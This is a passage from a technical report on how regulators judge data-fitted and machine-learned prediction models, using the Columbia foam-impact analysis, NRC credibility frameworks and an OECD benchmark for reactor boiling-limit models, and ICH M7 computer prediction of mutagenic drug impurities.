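After the accident, many people at NASA still doubted that foam could break a carbon panel, so the investigators tested it. On 7 July 2003, at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas, a compressed-gas gun fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at a panel that had flown on another shuttle. The block measured 19 by 11.5 by 5.5 inches and travelled at 777 feet per second (530 mph). Spaceflight Now reported that it made a ragged hole about 16 inches square. According to Warwick, Scott Hubbard, a member of the Board, said the test had established the "direct cause" of the accident.

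A similar shot in June had only cracked a panel. Some investigators had expected it to do more damage, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported, and the testers were then surprised by how much the July shot did. Between the two tests they had tilted the gun barrel by 30 degrees and aimed closer to the seal between two panels. If such changes can make the difference between a crack and a hole big enough to climb through, a single threshold angle is a poor summary of when a panel will break.

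The July test did not reproduce the accident exactly. The foam hit the panel at about 25 degrees, whereas analysis of the films suggested an angle of 10 to 20 degrees there, and the investigators had chosen the aiming point to produce high loads. The test showed that foam could make such a hole. Recorded sensor data and the wreckage added evidence that it had done so on Columbia, because both indicated a breach in the same area of the left wing.

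### The model's faults and the organisation's

Crater left out the dense layer in the tiles and gave no estimate of its own error, and nobody knew how accurate it was outside its tests. Spaceflight Now lists the Board's finding that NASA's tools for assessing such damage, including Crater, were "inadequate". But Crater's limits were on record, and both formulas had indicated possible penetration. The inputs, estimates of the foam's size and speed made during the flight, also proved remarkably accurate.

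The engineer who ran Crater worked for Boeing in Houston. He had formal training but had used the program only twice, and he had reservations about applying it to this foam. Until then, more experienced Boeing engineers in Huntington Beach, California, had performed or supervised every Crater analysis. Boeing finished moving the work to Houston that month, and nobody asked the California team for help. In October 2002 a shuttle programme assessment had predicted that moving Boeing's work would increase the risk to missions through the end of 2003, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate.

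Review of the result was weak. Managers relied on a tile specialist who was not an expert on the carbon panels. Before the analysis was complete, he told them that any damage would be a maintenance issue after landing. The Board found that safety staff attended the meetings but were largely silent.

The assessment team wanted military telescopes or satellites to photograph the wing, which might have replaced much of the guesswork with observation. The Defense Department had begun preparing to do so when the chair of the Mission Management Team, which was in charge of the flight, stopped the effort. The engineers then learned that they had to show a "mandatory" need for pictures. That meant showing that the damage might be dangerous, but they needed the pictures to show that it was. Managers had reversed the usual burden of proof, under which engineers must show that a flight is safe.

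Managers then heard less about the uncertainty at each step up the hierarchy. On 24 January the team briefed the flight's engineering support office for about 40 minutes. It stressed that it did not know where the foam had hit and that it was using Crater far outside the model's data. But the comparison of 1,920 cubic inches with 3 was in the last line of a slide whose title was about conservatism. Edward Tufte, an expert on the presentation of information, later suggested that the title should have been about the "irrelevance" of the models. An hour after the briefing, the office's manager summarised it for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but reported no safety problem, and he dealt with the carbon panels in a sentence or two. Nobody asked a technical question about the analysis. The foam does not appear in the official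 minutes.

NASA continued to rely on Crater during the accident investigation, and one of its working groups wanted to use the new impact tests to validate the model. This was one reason the Board took a more active part in the testing.

### From a decision in flight to an application

In January 2003, the engineers assessing the foam strike had eight days, and Columbia had to come down eventually whether or not they had a good model. It can be reasonable then to consult a model outside its data, provided that everyone treats the answer as a rough guess. An applicant for a licence has less excuse, because it can usually run another test, and the regulator can refuse the licence if the evidence is inadequate, leaving the aircraft on the ground or the reactor shut down.

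The rules for reactors and aircraft seats require test data from the same or similar conditions, so they would probably have excluded both estimates. Written limits alone would not have been enough, because Crater had them and the engineers reported the mismatch on a slide. The FAA's seat procedure requires a new sled test when a prediction exceeds the accepted limit, but there was no comparable rule for debris that was too big for Crater.

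A reviewer should also ask for evidence that the model is conservative under the new conditions, or for a safety margin large enough to cover the extrapolation. This applies even to a learned model whose test errors were all on the safe side. With Crater, anyone could compare 6 inches with 2. A neural network that takes in a whole image or flow field may have no such short list of inputs to check, yet it will still return a number for a case unlike any in its training data. Researchers have measured how well learned models predict, outside their training data, when boiling stops cooling reactor fuel. A regulator could require the applicant to treat any result from outside the agreed domain as missing. Under such a rule, the Columbia engineers would not have had to prove that they needed photographs.

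## Data-fitted models of the boiling limit in reactor fuel

Nuclear engineers have no complete physical theory of when boiling water will stop cooling a fuel rod properly, so they fit formulas to test data. The NRC has reviewed such formulas since it began work in 1975. Its staff have documented how they judge them, and most of the method applies equally well to a neural network. An international benchmark has compared 48 machine-learned models of the same phenomenon, partly on data outside their training range.

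### The boiling limit

In a pressurised-water reactor, small bubbles form on the hottest fuel rods and break away, and cooler water takes their place. This removes heat very efficiently. If a rod gives off too much heat, the bubbles are thought to crowd together and keep the water away from the rod's metal cladding, although nobody fully understands the mechanism. Steam then covers the surface and carries away much less heat. The fuel keeps producing heat at almost the same rate, so the cladding quickly gets hotter and may soften or melt.

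The critical heat flux is the heat flow per unit of surface area at which this happens. It depends on the pressure, the flow of water, the proportion of steam and the shape of the channel. In boiling-water reactors the usual problem is dryout, in which the thin film of water on a rod disappears. The temperature typically rises less sharply, but a rod left dry for long enough will still fail.

American reactors must stay below the limit in normal operation and in the disturbances expected during a plant's life, such as a loss of flow. For pressurised-water reactors, NRC guidance applies the 95/95 criterion to the hottest rod. For boiling-water reactors, at least 99.9% of the rods must stay below the limit. Crossing the limit does not always damage a rod, so the rule is somewhat cautious. The rule also restricts how much power a plant can produce, so owners have a reason to want accurate predictions.

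### Formulas fitted to tests

Engineers measure the critical heat flux on an electrically heated copy of part of a fuel assembly. They hold the pressure, flow and inlet temperature steady and slowly raise the power until the reading from a thermocouple inside a rod jumps, typically by 11 to 28°C in under a second. A full assembly for a pressurised-water reactor may have a 17-by-17 grid of rods, which would take too much power to heat, so they usually test a 5-by-5 or 6-by-6 grid.

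They then fit a formula that predicts the critical heat flux from about five to ten inputs. Physical reasoning may suggest its form, but the coefficients come from the tests, so the NRC treats even a formula with some physics in it as data-driven. The applicant must validate it against experiments and should not use it outside the range of those experiments.

The best-known general method is a 2006 look-up table that gives the critical heat flux in a tube 8 millimetres wide for each combination of pressure, flow and steam content. Correction factors extend it to other shapes, but fuel makers need more accuracy. The grids that hold the rods apart also stir the water, and their design may affect the critical heat flux more than any other input. Makers therefore develop formulas for particular fuel designs from tests with the real grids.

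### The NRC staff's safety case

In March 2019 Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, set out the NRC staff's approach in a draft for public comment. The document, also known as NUREG/KM-0013, is a general safety case for any model of the boiling limit. It starts from the claim that the model can be trusted and divides this into three goals:

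- The experimental data are appropriate.
- The developer generated the model in a logical way.
- The validation is sufficient, as shown by measuring the model's error.

The framework divides these goals further until a reviewer can compare each one with evidence. For each of the smallest goals, it ranks the possible evidence in levels from weakest to strongest and records which level the NRC has most often accepted. The levels show only an order, so level 2 evidence is stronger than level 1 evidence by an unknown amount. The level an applicant needs depends on what the model is for. Kaizer and colleagues compare this to crossing a bridge, where a commuter needs less evidence of the bridge's strength than the driver of an oversized load.

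Under the first goal, reviewers examine the laboratory, how accurate its measurements are and how closely the test rods resemble real fuel. They expect the laboratory to repeat some tests, because the spread of the results shows how uncertain the measurements are.

The second goal requires surprisingly little. Kaizer and colleagues write that a developer could even guess the formula and its coefficients, and the NRC would have no reason to reject the guess if it passed proper validation, behaved sensibly over its intended range and had a known uncertainty. The developer must still explain the method and identify the training data, meaning the measurements used to set the coefficients.

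Most of the evidence for the model must therefore come from validation. Applicants usually set aside 20 or 30% of the measurements for it. If they train and validate on the same data, they need a further check, such as dividing the data into several parts and refitting the model with each part left out in turn. Without such a check, the measured error will probably be smaller than the model's error on new data.

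The applicant must also measure the model's error by using the model as the plant will. In one example, a computer program divides a bundle of 25 rods into 1,728 cells, and the model makes a prediction for each. In a reactor analysis, nobody knows in advance where boiling will fail, so the analyst looks for the cell that seems closest to the limit. The validation should choose a cell the same way, even if a jump in the thermocouple reading showed that boiling failed in a different cell during the test.

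### Gaps in the data

An applicant usually defines the application domain by giving a lowest and highest value for each input. These ranges form a box with one dimension per input. As with Crater, the box can include untested combinations of inputs, and the problem gets worse as inputs are added. If the tests fill a rounded region that just touches every side of the box, they cover 79% of a box with two dimensions but only 8% of one with six.

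Kaizer and colleagues therefore distinguish the box from the smaller region of conditions in which analysts expect to use the model. The applicant should have validation data throughout this smaller region. The usual evidence is a set of plots, one for each pair of inputs, which means 15 plots for six inputs. These plots may not show a gap that appears only when three inputs are considered together. In 2019, Kaizer and colleagues knew of no method that could consider all the inputs at once.

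If the plant may operate in a region with sparse data, the applicant has to justify using the model there, for instance by showing that it errs on the safe side. Developers often make a formula predict a critical heat flux of zero when there is no flow. The real value is well above zero, because still water can cool a rod by boiling, so the prediction is known to be too low, and therefore conservative, even without data. In other regions the applicant may have to apply a penalty to the prediction.

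The software should also enforce the limits of the box. From weakest to strongest, the options are to rely on an analyst to notice a violation in the output, to issue a warning, to issue an error message, or to stop the calculation with an error. The NRC has most often accepted the last two, but none of the four detects a gap in the data inside the box.

### From errors to an operating limit

In a pressurised-water reactor, analysts compare the predicted critical heat flux with the actual heat flux at each point:

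DNBR = predicted critical heat flux / actual heat flux

DNBR stands for departure from nucleate boiling ratio. If the model were perfect, any ratio above 1 would be safe. To allow for its errors, the applicant divides the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one for each validation test. Let *μ* be the average of these results and *σ* their standard deviation. If they follow a bell curve, then:

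*L* = *μ* − *kσ*

DNBR limit = 1/*L* + *b*

The factor *k* comes from statistical tables and makes *L* a 95/95 lower bound on such results. It gets smaller as the number of tests grows. The small addition *b* often comes only from rounding up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 tests give an average of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Then *k* is about 1.76, *L* is 0.877 and 1/*L* is 1.141, which the applicant rounds up to a limit of 1.15. The hottest rod may therefore run at no more than 87% of the predicted critical heat flux. A model with half the scatter would have a limit of 1.07, and the same rod could give off about 7% more heat.

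For boiling-water reactors, the model's standard deviation goes into a separate calculation that also depends on the design of the core.

Both methods normally assume that the errors are similar throughout the domain. Kaizer and colleagues accept that this is probably untrue. Suppose 25 of the 500 tests combined low pressure with high flow, and the measured values in those tests averaged only 0.90 of the predictions, with the same scatter as elsewhere. These tests would raise the limit only from 1.15 to 1.16. A rod running at that limit would have about a 2% chance of losing good cooling under most conditions, but about a 29% chance at low pressure and high flow.

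The framework's term for this is a non-conservative subregion. Reviewers used to look for such regions by plotting the errors against one input at a time, which can hide a problem that depends on two. In 2015 Kaizer proposed examining three inputs together and applying a statistical test to any suspicious region. The method has found several such subregions, which then required more analysis or testing. But searching widely also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, 14 independent tests on sound data have a better than even chance of producing at least one.

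### The international benchmark

*Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2024) specified an exercise to test whether learned models could improve on the look-up table. The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), organised the exercise. Participants trained their models on a database published by the NRC of 24,579 measurements collected over 60 years, all from vertical tubes heated evenly along their length.

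The organisers held back another 560 measurements for a blind test. About 250 of these lay outside the range of the public data, 219 because the tube was wider than 16 millimetres and 34 because the mass flux (the flow of water per unit of area) exceeded 8,000 kilograms per square metre per second.

*Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, September 2025) presented the results for 48 models from 31 institutions. The NRC submitted one model, and the fuel maker Framatome submitted three. Thirty of the 48 models were neural networks, and 17 used decision trees, which sort each case with a series of yes-or-no questions.

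| Data | Measurements | Errors of the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Public database | 24,579 | A third to a fifth of the look-up table's |
| Blind, inside the public range | About 310 | A half to a third of the table's |
| Blind, tubes wider than 16 mm | 219 | As low as half the table's |
| Blind, mass flux above 8,000 | 34 | No comparison, as the table could not be used |

The first row favors the models because participants built them with these data, although the look-up table came from the same database. The second row is a fairer test, and the best models did well in it. They also beat the table in the wide tubes, but this is weak evidence in their favor because those tubes were outside the table's own data too. Models generally became much less accurate outside the public range. A regulator would need to know the actual size of the errors in each region, since a model can halve the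 table's error and still be too inaccurate for a reactor.

The neural networks lost more accuracy in wide tubes than the tree-based models did, but the trees don't necessarily capture the physics better. Outside its training range, an ordinary decision tree repeats the value it gives at the edge, while a network's predictions may rise or fall steeply. Repeating the edge value works well only if the critical heat flux changes little beyond that point.

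The organisers also asked for ten series of predictions, two for each input, in which that input varied in equal steps and the others stayed constant. Most models showed no obvious overfitting to noise in the measurements. They mostly agreed on the effects of flow and steam content where there were data. Where there were none, their predictions differed widely, even inside the public range. Good average accuracy over thousands of tests therefore did not guarantee accurate predictions in the gaps. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement would not prove them right, because they all learned from the same measurements.

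### A misleading input

Almost all the models used the heated length of the tube as an input. Le Corre and colleagues warn that length is clearly correlated with the critical heat flux in the database but does not cause it. A simple heat balance shows how such a correlation can arise. In an evenly heated tube, the water absorbs all the heat from the wall, so:

*q* = *G* × *D* × *h* × (*X*out − *X*in) / (4*L*)

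Here *q* is the heat flux, *G* the mass flux, *D* the diameter, *L* now the heated length and *h* the heat needed to boil a kilogram of water. *X* describes how much of the water's mass has turned to steam, and is negative when the water is below boiling point.

Most of the models received *G*, *D*, *L*, *X*out and the pressure, which determines *h*, so only the inlet condition was missing. If *G* is 2,000 kilograms per square metre per second, *D* is 8 millimetres, *h* is 1 megajoule per kilogram and *X* rises from −0.4 at the inlet to 0.2 at the outlet, the equation gives 1,200 kilowatts per square metre for a 2-metre tube and 600 for a 4-metre one. A network that learned which inlet conditions were typical in the experiments could therefore get much of the answer from this arithmetic, without learning why boiling fails.

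Real fuel rods heat the water unevenly, so the same arithmetic gives the average heat flux along the rod, not the flux at the point where boiling fails. In *Data Collection with Non-Uniform Axial Power*, Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues (2025) trained a network on data from evenly heated tubes, with length among its inputs. It predicted the results of other evenly heated tests well but did much worse on 888 tests with uneven heating. The use of length as an input may not be the only reason, since the network received no information about how the heating varied.

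Older methods, despite their long history of use, also had trouble extrapolating to the same data. The look-up table's typical error rose from about 20% to 36%, even with a correction for uneven heating. Two traditional formulas had typical errors of 74% and occasionally predicted a negative critical heat flux, which is physically impossible.

The benchmark's second phase is meant to cover uneven heating, ring-shaped channels and, later, bundles of rods. Participants will also try to estimate each prediction's uncertainty. In September 2025 the organisers were still preparing the final report on the first phase, and their plan for the bundles listed "Assessment for reactor safety analysis" with a question mark. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (Furlong, Salko and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same step from tubes to bundles with hybrid models, in which a learned part corrects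 a conventional prediction.

### Applying the framework to a neural network

Suppose a fuel maker wants to replace its formula with a neural network that has the same six inputs.

| Goal | Compared with an older formula |
|---|---|
| Appropriate experimental data | The same tests would serve both |
| Logical generation of the model | About as easy |
| Independent validation data | Harder |
| Justified use in sparse regions | Harder |
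| No obvious non-conservative subregions | Harder |
| Restriction to the application domain | As easy with six inputs |
| Calculation of the limit | The same, if the errors are representative |

The maker could not adopt a network from the benchmark as is, because the benchmark's plain tubes have no neighbouring rods or spacer grids. It would have to test its own fuel, as it does now. Explaining how it built the network should be easy, since it can record the training data, settings and final weights exactly. The framework does not require anyone to interpret each weight.

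Keeping the validation data independent takes more discipline. Developers often train many versions of a network and choose the one that does best on the data they set aside. Because those data influenced the choice, they no longer give a fair estimate of the error. A random split can also put nearly identical experiments in both the training and validation data. The developer could make validation more demanding by leaving a whole series of experiments out of training. Kaizer and colleagues describe a similar check, in which a developer trains a model on one pattern of heating along the rods and validates it on another.

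Conditions with little test data are a bigger problem. A developer can write a formula whose predicted limit falls to zero with the flow, but an ordinary network's prediction need not do so unless the developer builds that in. The developer would therefore find it harder to argue that the network's predictions are conservative where there are no tests.

Non-conservative subregions may also be smaller and harder to find in a neural network's predictions than in a formula's. A formula with ten coefficients can take only a limited range of shapes, so its errors tend to extend over wide regions, where some tests are likely to reveal them. A network can fit the tests well and still be wrong in a small region between them. Most of the benchmark models had more adjustable parameters than the public database had measurements, although training methods can limit overfitting.

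One practical advantage of networks is that they run quickly, so the maker could calculate millions of predictions and look for sudden jumps, negative values or trends that contradict known physics. This check would miss predictions that are wrong but plausible.

Better average accuracy can make a hidden error more dangerous. In the earlier example, the formula had a standard deviation of 0.07 and a limit of 1.15. Suppose the network halves the scatter, which lowers its limit to 1.07, and both models have an undiscovered region where the measured value would average only 0.90 of the prediction. A rod running at the formula's limit in that region would have about a 33% chance of losing good cooling. At the network's limit, the chance would be about 84%, because the lower limit leaves less margin for the error.

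The maker could offer to keep the limit at 1.15 until it had more experience with the network. That would be a sensible compromise, but the framework's separate goals make it difficult to weigh extra caution in one place against a weakness in another. Co-author Reed Anzalone acknowledged this difficulty at a November 2019 meeting, recorded in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2019), but thought reviewers could still consider the two together if they remembered to do so.

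### One framework or two

At the same meeting, Joshua Kaizer said there was "nothing special" about models of the boiling limit. He thought that, with some changes to the levels of evidence, the framework would suit any data-driven model. He has since pursued the idea at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), where he chairs the VVUQ 70 (verification, validation and uncertainty quantification) subcommittee on machine learning.

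Kaizer's *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* proposes a framework for assessing learned models that predict physical quantities. The paper treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which people have knowledge beyond the current data. A framework that works for learned models should therefore also work for physics-based ones.

He also wants to change how such frameworks are made. Most rely on experience and expert judgement, so they may miss kinds of error that nobody has seen before. NUREG/KM-0013 has this weakness because its usual levels of evidence describe what the NRC accepted in the past. He proposes starting instead from axioms, basic statements that must be true of any credible model, and asking whether the developer can reasonably show that each one holds.

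A single framework would avoid the FDA's difficulty with hybrid device models, whose physics-based and learned parts fall under different guidance. It would also stop an old formula from gaining credibility merely because it has a physically sensible form, as Crater does.

The main argument for treating the two kinds of model separately is that physical laws, unlike patterns in past measurements, can support predictions beyond the data. Kaizer's approach can account for this by counting the laws as extra knowledge. But the applicant and the regulator would still have to agree on how far that knowledge supports a particular prediction, and the fitted parts of the model would remain in doubt. The two kinds also need different checks, because the usual way of verifying a simulation does not work for most neural networks.

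A common framework also needs a better way to decide whether a new case is close enough to the data. The benchmark organisers used one method that considers all five inputs together. They calculated the convex hull of the public data, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains every point, and measured how much it would have to grow to include each blind measurement. They counted a prediction as interpolation if the hull did not have to grow. This is more precise than a box, but the hull can still contain large empty spaces, and the benchmark models disagreed in such spaces.

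The case for a common framework is strong for models with a handful of inputs. The NRC already judges fitted formulas mainly by their data and errors, and it could judge a neural network the same way. This is harder for models with many inputs. Plotting every pair of inputs takes 15 plots for six inputs but 499,500 for an image of 1,000 pixels, so a regulator would need another way to judge whether a new image resembles the ones in the tests.

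## Computer prediction of mutagenic impurities in medicines

Since 2014, an international guideline has let drug makers use two computer programs, one of them fitted to data, to predict whether an impurity in a medicine is likely to cause mutations. If neither program flags a concern, they can usually skip the laboratory test. Nuclear fuel makers, by contrast, still have to test their own fuel even if they have a fitted formula for its boiling limit.

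### Impurities and the Ames test

Chemists make many drugs from reactive ingredients, and traces of these ingredients and their by-products can remain in the finished medicine. Other impurities form as the drug breaks down in storage. Some of these impurities react with DNA and cause mutations, which can lead to cancer. Toxicologists generally assume that no dose of such a chemical is free of risk, so the ordinary limits on impurities are too lax for it.

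The standard way to detect a mutagen is the Ames test, which the American biochemist Bruce Ames developed in the 1970s. Technicians expose bacteria to the chemical being tested. The bacteria have a defective gene that stops them from growing normally, but if the chemical causes a mutation that repairs the gene, a bacterium can multiply into a visible colony. Laboratories normally use five strains, with and without rat liver extract, because the liver can turn a harmless chemical into a mutagen. Under a common rule, the result is positive if the chemical at least doubles the number of colonies in any strain. About 87% of the chemicals that test positive also cause cancer in rats or mice, as Honma, Kitazawa and colleagues (2018) note in *Improvement of quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) tools for predicting Ames mutagenicity*.

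Impurities are hard to test because they occur in tiny amounts and may be unstable, so chemists cannot always isolate or make enough to test on bacteria. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and industry agree on common requirements, therefore allowed computer predictions in its M7 guideline. *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* (Honma, 2025) describes M7 as the first international guideline to formally accept such predictions in place of biological tests when assessing risks to human health.

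### Two methods and an expert

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the current guideline, *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities*, in 2023. Under it, the drug maker first searches for existing test results. If there are none, the company runs two quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) programs, which predict the result of an Ames test from the impurity's chemical structure.

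One program must use rules written by experts to search the molecule for structural alerts, which are groups of atoms known to react with DNA or to turn into something that does. The other must be statistical. It is trained on thousands of past Ames test results to identify which molecular fragments and properties tend to go with a positive result.

If neither program finds an alert, the maker may treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without further testing. If either does, the maker can keep the impurity below a very low limit or run an Ames test. The result of a properly conducted test takes precedence over the prediction. The maker can also dismiss an alert if the drug itself has the same group of atoms in the same position and has tested negative.

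When the programs disagree, Honma and colleagues treat a positive result from either as a sign of risk. The maker must then either run the test or justify a different conclusion, usually through expert review. An expert might know, for example, that a neighbouring part of the molecule keeps the suspicious group from reacting.

Sometimes a program has too little information about a type of molecule to make a prediction. EMA's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers on assessment and control of DNA reactive* (2023) does not let the maker count this as a negative result. An expert can compare the impurity with similar chemicals that have Ames results, examine whether it could react with DNA, or use another program of the same type that covers it. EMA considers a mutagen unlikely to fall outside the types of molecule a program covers, because chemists understand well which structures react with DNA.

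Expert review is optional when both programs give a clear answer, and an expert may overrule a positive prediction as well as a negative one. Overruling a positive prediction carries some of the danger seen in the Columbia case, where engineers found reasons to discount an alarming result. But the drug maker must give its reasons in writing, and a regulator who doubts them can ask for an Ames test if there is enough of the impurity to test.

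### Limits on the dose

An impurity with an alert may stay in the medicine untested if patients take no more than 1.5 micrograms of it a day. ICH calls this limit the threshold of toxicological concern. At that dose, the calculated extra lifetime risk of cancer is below 1 in 100,000.

Toxicologists calculate the limit for a mutagenic impurity from the dose that gives tumours to half of the test animals, assuming that risk falls in proportion to dose. Reducing the risk from 1 in 2 to 1 in 100,000 therefore means dividing the dose by 50,000. For ethylene oxide, a gas used in chemical manufacturing, the dose for rats is 21.3 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 50,000 and multiplying by a human weight of 50 kilograms gives a limit of 21.3 micrograms (µg) a day. The general limit of 1.5 µg a day is for chemicals without such data, so toxicologists set it low enough to cover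 nearly all of them. For shorter treatments the limit is higher, up to 120 µg a day for a month or less.

The dose limits give much less protection against a mutagen that both programs miss than against one that a program has flagged. If both miss it, the maker treats the impurity as harmless and the 1.5 µg limit does not apply. For long-term medicines, the guideline suggests considering laboratory tests above 1 mg a day, even when both predictions are negative. One milligram is 667 times the general limit, so the same arithmetic gives a lifetime risk of up to about 1 in 150 for a mutagen just potent enough to need the 1.5 µg limit. The true risk would probably be much smaller, since most mutagens are weaker and ICH considers the method very cautious. An impurity would also have to make up 1% of a 100 mg daily dose to reach 1 mg.

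The 1.5 µg limit is too high for some especially potent chemical families, including the nitrosamines. Two nitrosamines were found in the blood-pressure drug valsartan in 2018, which led to a worldwide recall. The limit for one of them, NDMA, is 0.0959 µg a day. Toxicologists already knew that NDMA was a carcinogen, but chemists had not expected it to form during manufacture, and a QSAR tool can assess only the structures that someone enters.

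Regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan have since accepted a second kind of prediction for nitrosamines that have no cancer data of their own. The method scores molecular features that raise or lower potency, and the score determines the permitted dose. Honma calls the method provisional. An ICH working group has been preparing common limits for nitrosamines since June 2024.

### The OECD principles

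Under M7, prediction programs should meet five principles that the OECD published in 2004, but M7 does not approve particular programs. *The New OECD (Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, a webinar by the computational toxicology society ASCCT, lists the principles. EMA explains what they mean for Ames predictions.

| Principle | For an Ames prediction |
|---|---|
| Defined endpoint | The training data come from Ames tests done to the standard protocol |
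| Unambiguous algorithm | The developer discloses the method and says whether it uses expert rules or statistics |
| Defined domain of applicability | The program warns the user when it lacks the information for a reliable prediction |
| Measures of fit, robustness and predictivity | The developer tests the program on its training data, by cross-validation and on outside data, and shows that it is not overfitted |
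| Mechanistic interpretation, if possible | An expert can relate the prediction to a way of damaging DNA |

The first principle resembles a context of use, since it ties the model to one exact question. The last principle applies only "if possible", so it does not rule out a neural network that nobody can fully interpret. Regulators can ask the maker for a standard report on how a program meets all five principles.

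A program can satisfy these principles and still give a bad answer for a particular molecule. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds four principles for individual predictions. As ASCCT summarises them, the user must have entered the correct structure, the substance must lie within the program's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the outcome must suit its purpose. When a conclusion draws on several predictions, as under M7, the regulator assesses each one and then the combined result. A second edition (2024) added a standard form for reporting combined results.

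### The challenge projects

Tests on published data had overstated how well QSAR tools performed. Honma and colleagues cite two tools that detected 73% and 78% of the mutagens in a public collection. Four tools detected only 17 to 43% of the mutagens among the drug company Roche's unpublished chemicals. The public data probably overlapped with the data used to build the tools.

Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences ran a fairer test, using the mostly confidential Ames results that companies had been sending Japan's government for new industrial chemicals since 1979. From 2014 to 2017, the institute gave 12 developers the structures of 12,140 of these chemicals in three batches, without the results. At least 85% of the chemicals had no Ames result in public databases or the developers' own databases. The developers submitted predictions from 17 tools. After each batch, they received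 the results and could use them to improve the tools before the next one.

In a second project, from 2020 to 2022, 21 teams from 11 countries trained models, including deep neural networks, on the earlier chemicals and predicted the results for 1,589 new ones (Furuhama, Kitazawa and colleagues, *Evaluation of QSAR models for predicting mutagenicity*). The table combines figures from that paper with averages for the first project from *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship*. Sensitivity is the share of real mutagens that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-mutagens that it clears.

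| Batch | Chemicals | Average sensitivity | Average specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 3,902 | 56.7% | 77.7% |
| 2015–16 | 3,829 | 58.0% | 84.2% |
| 2016–17 | 4,409 | 57.1% | 79.9% |
| 2020–22 | 1,589 | 46.3% | 87.5% |

The average tool missed more than four in ten mutagens, even after its developers had seen thousands of additional results. In the second project, sensitivity ranged from 20 to 77%. Teams that had also taken part in the first project averaged 56%, so newcomers account for much of the drop in average sensitivity, but the experienced teams had not clearly improved. Tools detected a larger share of strong mutagens, about 69% in the first batch.

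A negative prediction from a single tool is weak evidence that a chemical is not a mutagen. About 15% of the chemicals in the first project were mutagens, compared with about 8% of those that an average tool predicted were not.

Prediction tools performed better when they could leave chemicals outside their domain unclassified. One rule-based tool in the second project detected 96% of the strong mutagens when it assessed only the 36% of chemicals inside its domain, but 76% when it had to assess every chemical. Uesawa (2024), in *Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures*, found the same tendency across 109 models from both projects. This supports EMA's refusal to treat a missing prediction as a negative one.

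### Comparison with the laboratory

Two laboratories running the Ames test on the same chemical agree about 85% of the time. Honma and colleagues point out that the better tools reached a similar accuracy (the share of all predictions that were right). Honma's 2025 review also cites an accuracy of about 85% as a sign of progress, comparing it with earlier sensitivities of under 50%.

These comparisons make the tools look better than they are. Mutagens were so rare in the first project, as Uesawa notes, that a program calling every chemical harmless would have been right 85.5% of the time without detecting any mutagens. The estimate of laboratory agreement comes from American data in which 35% of the chemicals were mutagens. If the disagreements there went equally in both directions, then of every 100 chemicals, the first laboratory would find 35 mutagens and the second would fail to confirm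 7.5 of them. The second laboratory would therefore confirm about 79% of the first's mutagens, well above the average tool's 57%.

Errors in the test make the tools look somewhat worse than they are. Before the second project, the institute re-examined 1,565 test reports, mostly positive ones, and reclassified 60 chemicals. Honma and colleagues also describe two chemicals that most tools flagged but were officially negative. Both had produced weak but repeatable increases in colonies, so the tools may have been right.

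### Independent and shared errors

M7 relies on two programs partly so that one can catch what the other misses. *Mutagenicity Assessment Under ICH M7*, from Instem, which sells such software, calls the two methods "independent lines of evidence". The second program helps less if the methods are not independent.

Suppose each program misses 20% of mutagens. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss the same one is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they learned from the same data and have exactly the same gaps, the second program adds nothing and the joint miss rate stays at 20%. In general, for two programs with the same miss rate *p*:

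joint miss rate = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical.

In a more realistic, intermediate case, 10 of 100 mutagens are of a type that appears in nobody's data, so every program misses them. Each program also misses 10 of the other 90, independently of the other programs.

| Errors | Missed by two programs | Missed by three |
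|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 of 100 | 0.8 |
| One shared gap | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Identical | 20 | 20 |

When programs miss the same mutagens, adding a third or even a tenth hardly helps. Adding programs also raises the number of false alarms. If two programs each wrongly flag 20% of harmless chemicals and their errors are independent, 36% of harmless chemicals will be flagged by at least one program.

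In the first challenge project, all the tools missed the same 18 of 672 strong mutagens, which is evidence that they share gaps. If 17 tools had each missed a third of the mutagens independently, the chance of them all missing even one of the same chemicals would have been about 1 in 200,000. The 18 chemicals also weaken EMA's argument that chemists know the dangerous structures well.

Shared data probably help explain why the tools make similar errors. Furuhama and colleagues report that developers built many of the tools from the same public collections of Ames results. Experts who write rules draw on much of the same published research, so a rule-based program is not fully independent of a statistical one. The challenge projects gave every team the same 12,000 results, which may have improved individual tools but made their remaining errors more alike.

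Both kinds of program can also be weak on the same chemical family. *A local QSAR model based on the stability of nitrenium ions* tested commercial tools on unpublished aromatic amines, which are common ingredients in drug synthesis. The tools detected between 35% and 63% of the mutagens. A calculation of the stability of the reactive ion that these chemicals form detected 75%, but it wrongly flagged 38% of the non-mutagens. A check based on chemistry instead of past Ames results is more likely to reveal a shared weakness than another program trained on the same data. Regulators could also measure this weakness by counting the mutagens that both programs in a pair miss in a blind test.

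### Why this prediction was admissible

Regulators accepted these predictions for reasons other than high accuracy. The programs have high influence, in the terms of the FDA's seven-step framework for AI models, because a maker may run no test, but other features of the problem compensated for this.

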